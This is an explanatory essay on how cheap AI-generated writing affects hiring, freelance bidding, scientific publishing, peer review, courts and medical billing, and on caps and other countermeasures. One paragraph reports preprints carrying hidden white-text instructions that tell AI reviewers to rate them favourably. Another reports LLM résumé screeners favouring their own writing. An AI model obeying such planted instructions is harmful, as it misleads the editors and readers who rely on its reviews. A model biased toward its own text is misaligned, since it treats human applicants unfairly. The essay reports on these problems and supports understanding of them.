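Suppose an employer has ten hours to read applications and spends 15 minutes on each, enough for 40. Of the 100 applicants, 30 are good. Careful letters come from 80% of the good applicants and 20% of the others, or 24 + 14 = 38 people. The employer reads those 38 letters and finds the 24 good applicants. Then AI makes applying easier, and another 100 people apply, of whom 10 are good.

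| Good applicants the employer finds | 100 apply | 200 apply |
|---|---|---|
| A careful letter is still a useful sign | 24 | 20 |
| Every letter looks careful | 12 | 8 |

In this example, losing the sign does more damage than the extra applications. The employer could spend three minutes on each of the 200 applicants, but will more likely buy software to sort them. Applicants then have less reason to write a careful letter, since no person may read it, and more reason to generate whatever the software scores highly.

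Applicants also respond to one another. Suppose 100 people each want one interview a month, but employers offer only 80. To get one interview each at the current success rate, everyone needs to send 1.25 times as many applications as last month. Employers still offer 80 interviews, so the success rate falls, and the next month everyone needs to send 1.25 times as many again. This feedback loop has a gain of 1.25. The time it took to write applications used to stop the growth early, but AI removes most of that limit.

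### Cover letters on a freelance site

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers bid for them. The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, and 2.7 million applications made between January 2021 and July 2024. An LLM scored each cover letter from 0 to 18 for how well it fitted the job advert.

| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
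|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Applications the employer considered, judging by clicks | about 12 | about 17 |
| Chance that an application wins the job (before = 1) | 1 | 0.45 |
| Average letter score (the later figure is for spring and summer 2024) | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut that helped as much as a letter one standard deviation better | $26 | $15 |

Before ChatGPT, freelancers spent only about a minute and a half on an average application. But those who spent longer wrote letters that fitted the job better, and once hired they were more likely to earn a five-star rating. After ChatGPT's release, a good letter no longer predicted a good rating. Among letters written with the site's own AI tool, the highest-scoring ones were those freelancers had spent the least time on.

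Most of the growth in applications came from more freelancers applying, and much less came from each one applying more often. Although the later period was about three months shorter, the number of freelancers applying rose by 46%, and the average freelancer sent 12.8 applications, up from 10.4. Some of the new applicants probably had reasons other than AI for applying.

Galdin and Silbert estimated the effect on who gets hired by modelling the market before ChatGPT. They inferred each freelancer's ability and costs from the bid and the time spent on the application, then simulated the same market without letters. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Able freelancers tended to have higher costs, so they couldn't make up for the loss by cutting their prices. Average wages fell by 5%, but the total benefit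 to employers and freelancers fell by only 1%, because employers paid less for the weaker work.

The simulation removes all the information in letters and gives employers no new way to judge people, but real letters kept some of their influence. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), which studied the same site's AI tool, found that the link between a well-tailored letter and an employer's reply weakened by about half, and that employers relied more on freelancers' past reviews. Reviews are harder to fake, but talented newcomers don't have any.

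Help with writing doesn't always hide ability. Before ChatGPT, Emma Wiles, Zanele Munyikwa and John Horton ran an experiment with nearly half a million jobseekers on an online labour platform and gave some of them software that corrected their résumés. Jobseekers who got the software were 8% more likely to find work, and their employers were no less satisfied. Correcting grammar can make an applicant's skill easier to see, but an LLM can produce the very evidence that employers use to judge skill.

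### Software that prefers its own writing

When LLMs also screen applications, they may favour their own writing. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) describes simulations in which an LLM shortlisted four of ten candidates from summaries of their résumés. All three models tested, including GPT-4o, preferred résumés they had written to human-written ones. Depending on the occupation, candidates whose résumés were written by the screening model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates with human-written résumés. Simple changes, such as instructing the model to ignore where the text came from, cut the bias by more than half.

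These were simulations, and real employers use other information too. But the result gives applicants a reason to find out which model an employer uses and write with it. If many employers use that model, people who write without help are at a disadvantage with all of them, as in any algorithmic monoculture.

### More papers, and prose that misleads

In science, *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 2.1 million preprints, papers posted online before peer review. It checked the abstracts for signs of AI use and compared researchers' output before and after their first AI-assisted paper with that of similar researchers who showed no such signs. AI users' output rose by 36% on arXiv, the main archive for physics, mathematics and computer science, by 53% on a biology archive and by 60% on a social science archive.

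The gains were largest for people who probably didn't grow up writing English. Gains ranged from 43% to 89% for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, compared with 24% to 46% for those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. This is a real benefit, since a chemist with good results no longer has to spend weeks writing them up in a second language.

But it has become harder to judge a paper by its prose. Among papers without signs of AI, those with longer words and sentences were more likely to appear in a peer-reviewed journal or conference, while among AI-assisted papers, those with longer words and sentences were less likely to. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, showed the same reversal. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that busy editors will fall back on authors' reputations and employers, which would hurt many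 of the people AI had just helped.

The study doesn't prove that AI caused the extra output. Researchers who write more papers have more chances to be caught using AI, and they may adopt it just when they have a lot to publish. The data also end in June 2024, so they offer little evidence about newer models that can do much of the research as well as the writing.

### Individual gains and a narrower science

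AI could also affect what scientists choose to study. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received almost five times as many citations. But batches of AI papers covered a range of subjects about 4.6% narrower than batches of other papers, measured by how far the subjects spread from each batch's centre. Papers that cited the same AI study were also 22% less likely to cite one another.

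Most of the AI in the study was older software for finding patterns in data, so the result has little to do with AI-written text, although it looks like the same externality as in the experiment with AI-assisted short stories. The 4.6% is the difference between AI papers and other papers. Since AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, science as a whole has narrowed by far less, if at all.

Hao and colleagues suggest that AI draws researchers towards subjects with plenty of data. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, had the opposite effect, perhaps because it supplied data where there had been none. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) found that basic research on proteins with no known structure rose by 15% to 40% relative to proteins whose structure scientists already knew.

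### Reviewers use AI too

Peer reviewers are unpaid and short of time, and many now use LLMs, as authors do. In 2024 Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated that LLMs had written or heavily edited between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews for four AI conferences. The share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline. In November 2025 Pangram Labs, which sells an AI detector, examined about 76,000 reviews for ICLR's 2026 conference and classed 21% as entirely AI-written. The two figures measure different things, so they can't be compared to get an exact growth rate.

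Some authors have begun to write for AI reviewers. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 preprints with hidden instructions, in white or tiny type, telling AI systems to review them favourably. These cases are few, but they complete the loop described earlier, in which authors use AI to write, reviewers use AI to read, and authors then adjust the text to suit the AI.

AI can also improve reviewing when a person stays in charge. For the ICLR 2025 conference, organisers randomly chose reviews to receive private comments from an AI system, which pointed out vague or mistaken criticisms. About 27% of the reviewers who received comments revised their reviews, usually making them longer and more specific. More specific reviews help authors understand a decision, but revising them adds to reviewers' work.

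### arXiv's cap

*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The monthly number took about eight years to double, then about two years to double again. The September 2026 submissions also produced almost 9,000 support requests. arXiv relies on volunteers to reject papers that fall below its standards, and before AI they had to restrain only the rare author who submitted far more than a person could normally write.

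From 1 October 2026, each submitter may send arXiv up to two papers a month and have up to three under consideration at once. According to Gault (2026), arXiv's moderators were seeing an increase in narrow papers, studies split into several papers, and dense AI-written text. A fairly small group of authors took up much of the moderators' time, which delayed other people's papers by days or weeks.

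Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that submissions still reached a record 42,152 in October. Submissions usually rise in autumn, but they grew by 4% between September and October 2026, compared with about a sixth in the same period of 2024, so the cap may have held some papers back. One month of data is too little to tell whether it worked.

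The physics blogger telescoper (2026) points out that the cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, so a large team can take turns. The biologist Avasthi (2026) objects to the principle, because the limit ties the pace of science to the hours volunteers can spare rather than to how much research people are doing. Rejected papers also count towards the limit. Boboris describes the cap as a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools, and it would be hard to defend as a permanent rule if AI keeps speeding up good research.

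Other archives have tried blunter measures. SocArXiv, a social science archive, turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025, partly to ease the pressure on moderators, according to its director, Cohen (2026). In May 2026 arXiv threatened authors who use AI carelessly with a one-year ban. Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026) quotes doubts that arXiv's staff could enforce such rules on so many papers.

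### Courts and invented cases

A citation in a court filing once showed that someone had looked up an earlier case, but LLMs can invent cases that look real. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited six invented cases. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a worldwide database of decisions in which a court found or suspected AI-invented material. It had more than 700 entries by December 2025. Charlotin said that year that new cases had gone from about two a week to two or three a day. Many of the cases involved filings by people without a lawyer.

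These numbers are small compared with the tens of millions of cases that American courts receive every year. The database misses fabrications that nobody noticed, and part of the rise may come from judges checking more carefully. Even so, fines have not stopped the practice, perhaps because many offenders don't know that a fluent answer can be false.

Judges' own checks have also failed. In 2025 a Georgia appeals court threw out an order in a divorce case because the trial judge had signed a draft by one side's lawyer that cited nonexistent cases. The same year, two federal judges withdrew faulty rulings and told the Senate that members of their staff had used AI.

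Still, an invented case is one of the easier faults to correct, because anyone can look it up, software can check it automatically, and a named person signed the filing. A long filing that cites real cases for a weak argument takes a judge much longer to deal with, and it won't appear in Charlotin's database.

Cheap legal writing also fills a serious need. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help, or not enough, with 92% of their serious civil legal problems. For a tenant facing eviction, the only realistic alternative to an AI system may be no help at all. Courts could reasonably accept a larger number of imperfect filings so that more people can defend themselves.

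### Medical bills

American hospitals and insurers have automated parts of their payment disputes. In a 2025 survey by state insurance regulators, 84% of health insurers used AI or machine learning in some part of their business. Among hospitals that used predictive AI, the share using it to simplify or automate billing rose by 25 percentage points between 2023 and 2024, according to federal data. In January 2026, Michelle Mello and colleagues described the result in *Health Affairs* as an arms race.

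These figures show that both sides have the software, but not that they are in an arms race, with each responding to the other, or that denials or costs have risen as a result. To find out, researchers would need to follow individual claims and record which steps software handled.

Patients could benefit from using AI to appeal denied insurance claims. Insurers selling plans through the federal marketplace denied about one in five claims in 2023. Patients appealed fewer than 1% of the denials, although insurers reversed their decision in 44% of those appeals, according to the health research organisation KFF. An appeal takes time and confidence that a sick person may not have, so the effort of writing one is mainly an obstacle and a poor guide to who deserves payment. If AI raised the share of denials appealed to 10%, insurers would have more than ten times as many appeals to answer. The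 new appeals would probably succeed less often than the old ones, but many people would receive money they were owed.

### Making submissions costly again

STOC, a leading annual conference on theoretical computer science, has tried the most thorough reforms. Its organisers say in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them. A paper can therefore be correct and valuable even if its authors can't explain it, so effort is no longer a reliable sign of quality, even for good work. Other conferences were also growing fast. ICLR had 12,000 submissions for 2025, 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027.

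For its 2027 conference, STOC limits each author to five papers, publishes every submission with the authors' names, and requires a 20- to 30-minute video talk. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, an author must give the talk personally, a paper without a video counts as withdrawn, and reviewers may reject a paper because the talk is poor. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides. STOC's call for papers also allows reviewers to use LLMs if the authors consent.

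Submissions still rose under the rules. STOC lists 1,665, about twice as many as in each of the two previous years and more than the 1,200 to 1,600 the organisers had expected, though there might have been even more without the rules. Decisions are due in February 2027, so there is no evidence yet on whether the videos help reviewers choose better papers.

Watching all 1,665 video talks, at 25 minutes each, would also take about 694 hours, or seven hours for each of the 99 committee members if only one person watches each talk. Reviewers don't have to watch them, which saves time but weakens the test. An author could also read out an AI-written explanation. A live interview would be harder to fake because the reviewer can ask a question the author hasn't prepared for.

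Interviews take even more time, unless software conducts them. Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel tested this in 2025 with 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs. They randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer or an AI voice agent, and let some choose. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. The AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, and more of the people hired were still there after a month. Automation therefore doesn't have to make selection worse, at least when it collects evidence that applicants can't easily generate in advance.

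Caps and fees limit only the number of submissions. The US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, limited scientists to six grant applications a year from September 2025, after one had sent more than 40 in a single round. A cap works well when a few people send a great many submissions, but it does little when the growth comes from newcomers, as on Freelancer.com. A fee discourages both groups, but an amount that a company's laboratory could easily afford could keep out a student in a poor country.

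Relying on reputation takes a busy reader the least effort, but it is hardest on outsiders. Since January 2026, new arXiv authors have needed an endorsement from an established author. Before then, an academic email address was enough. A scientist who uses AI to write good English may still not know anyone who could endorse them.
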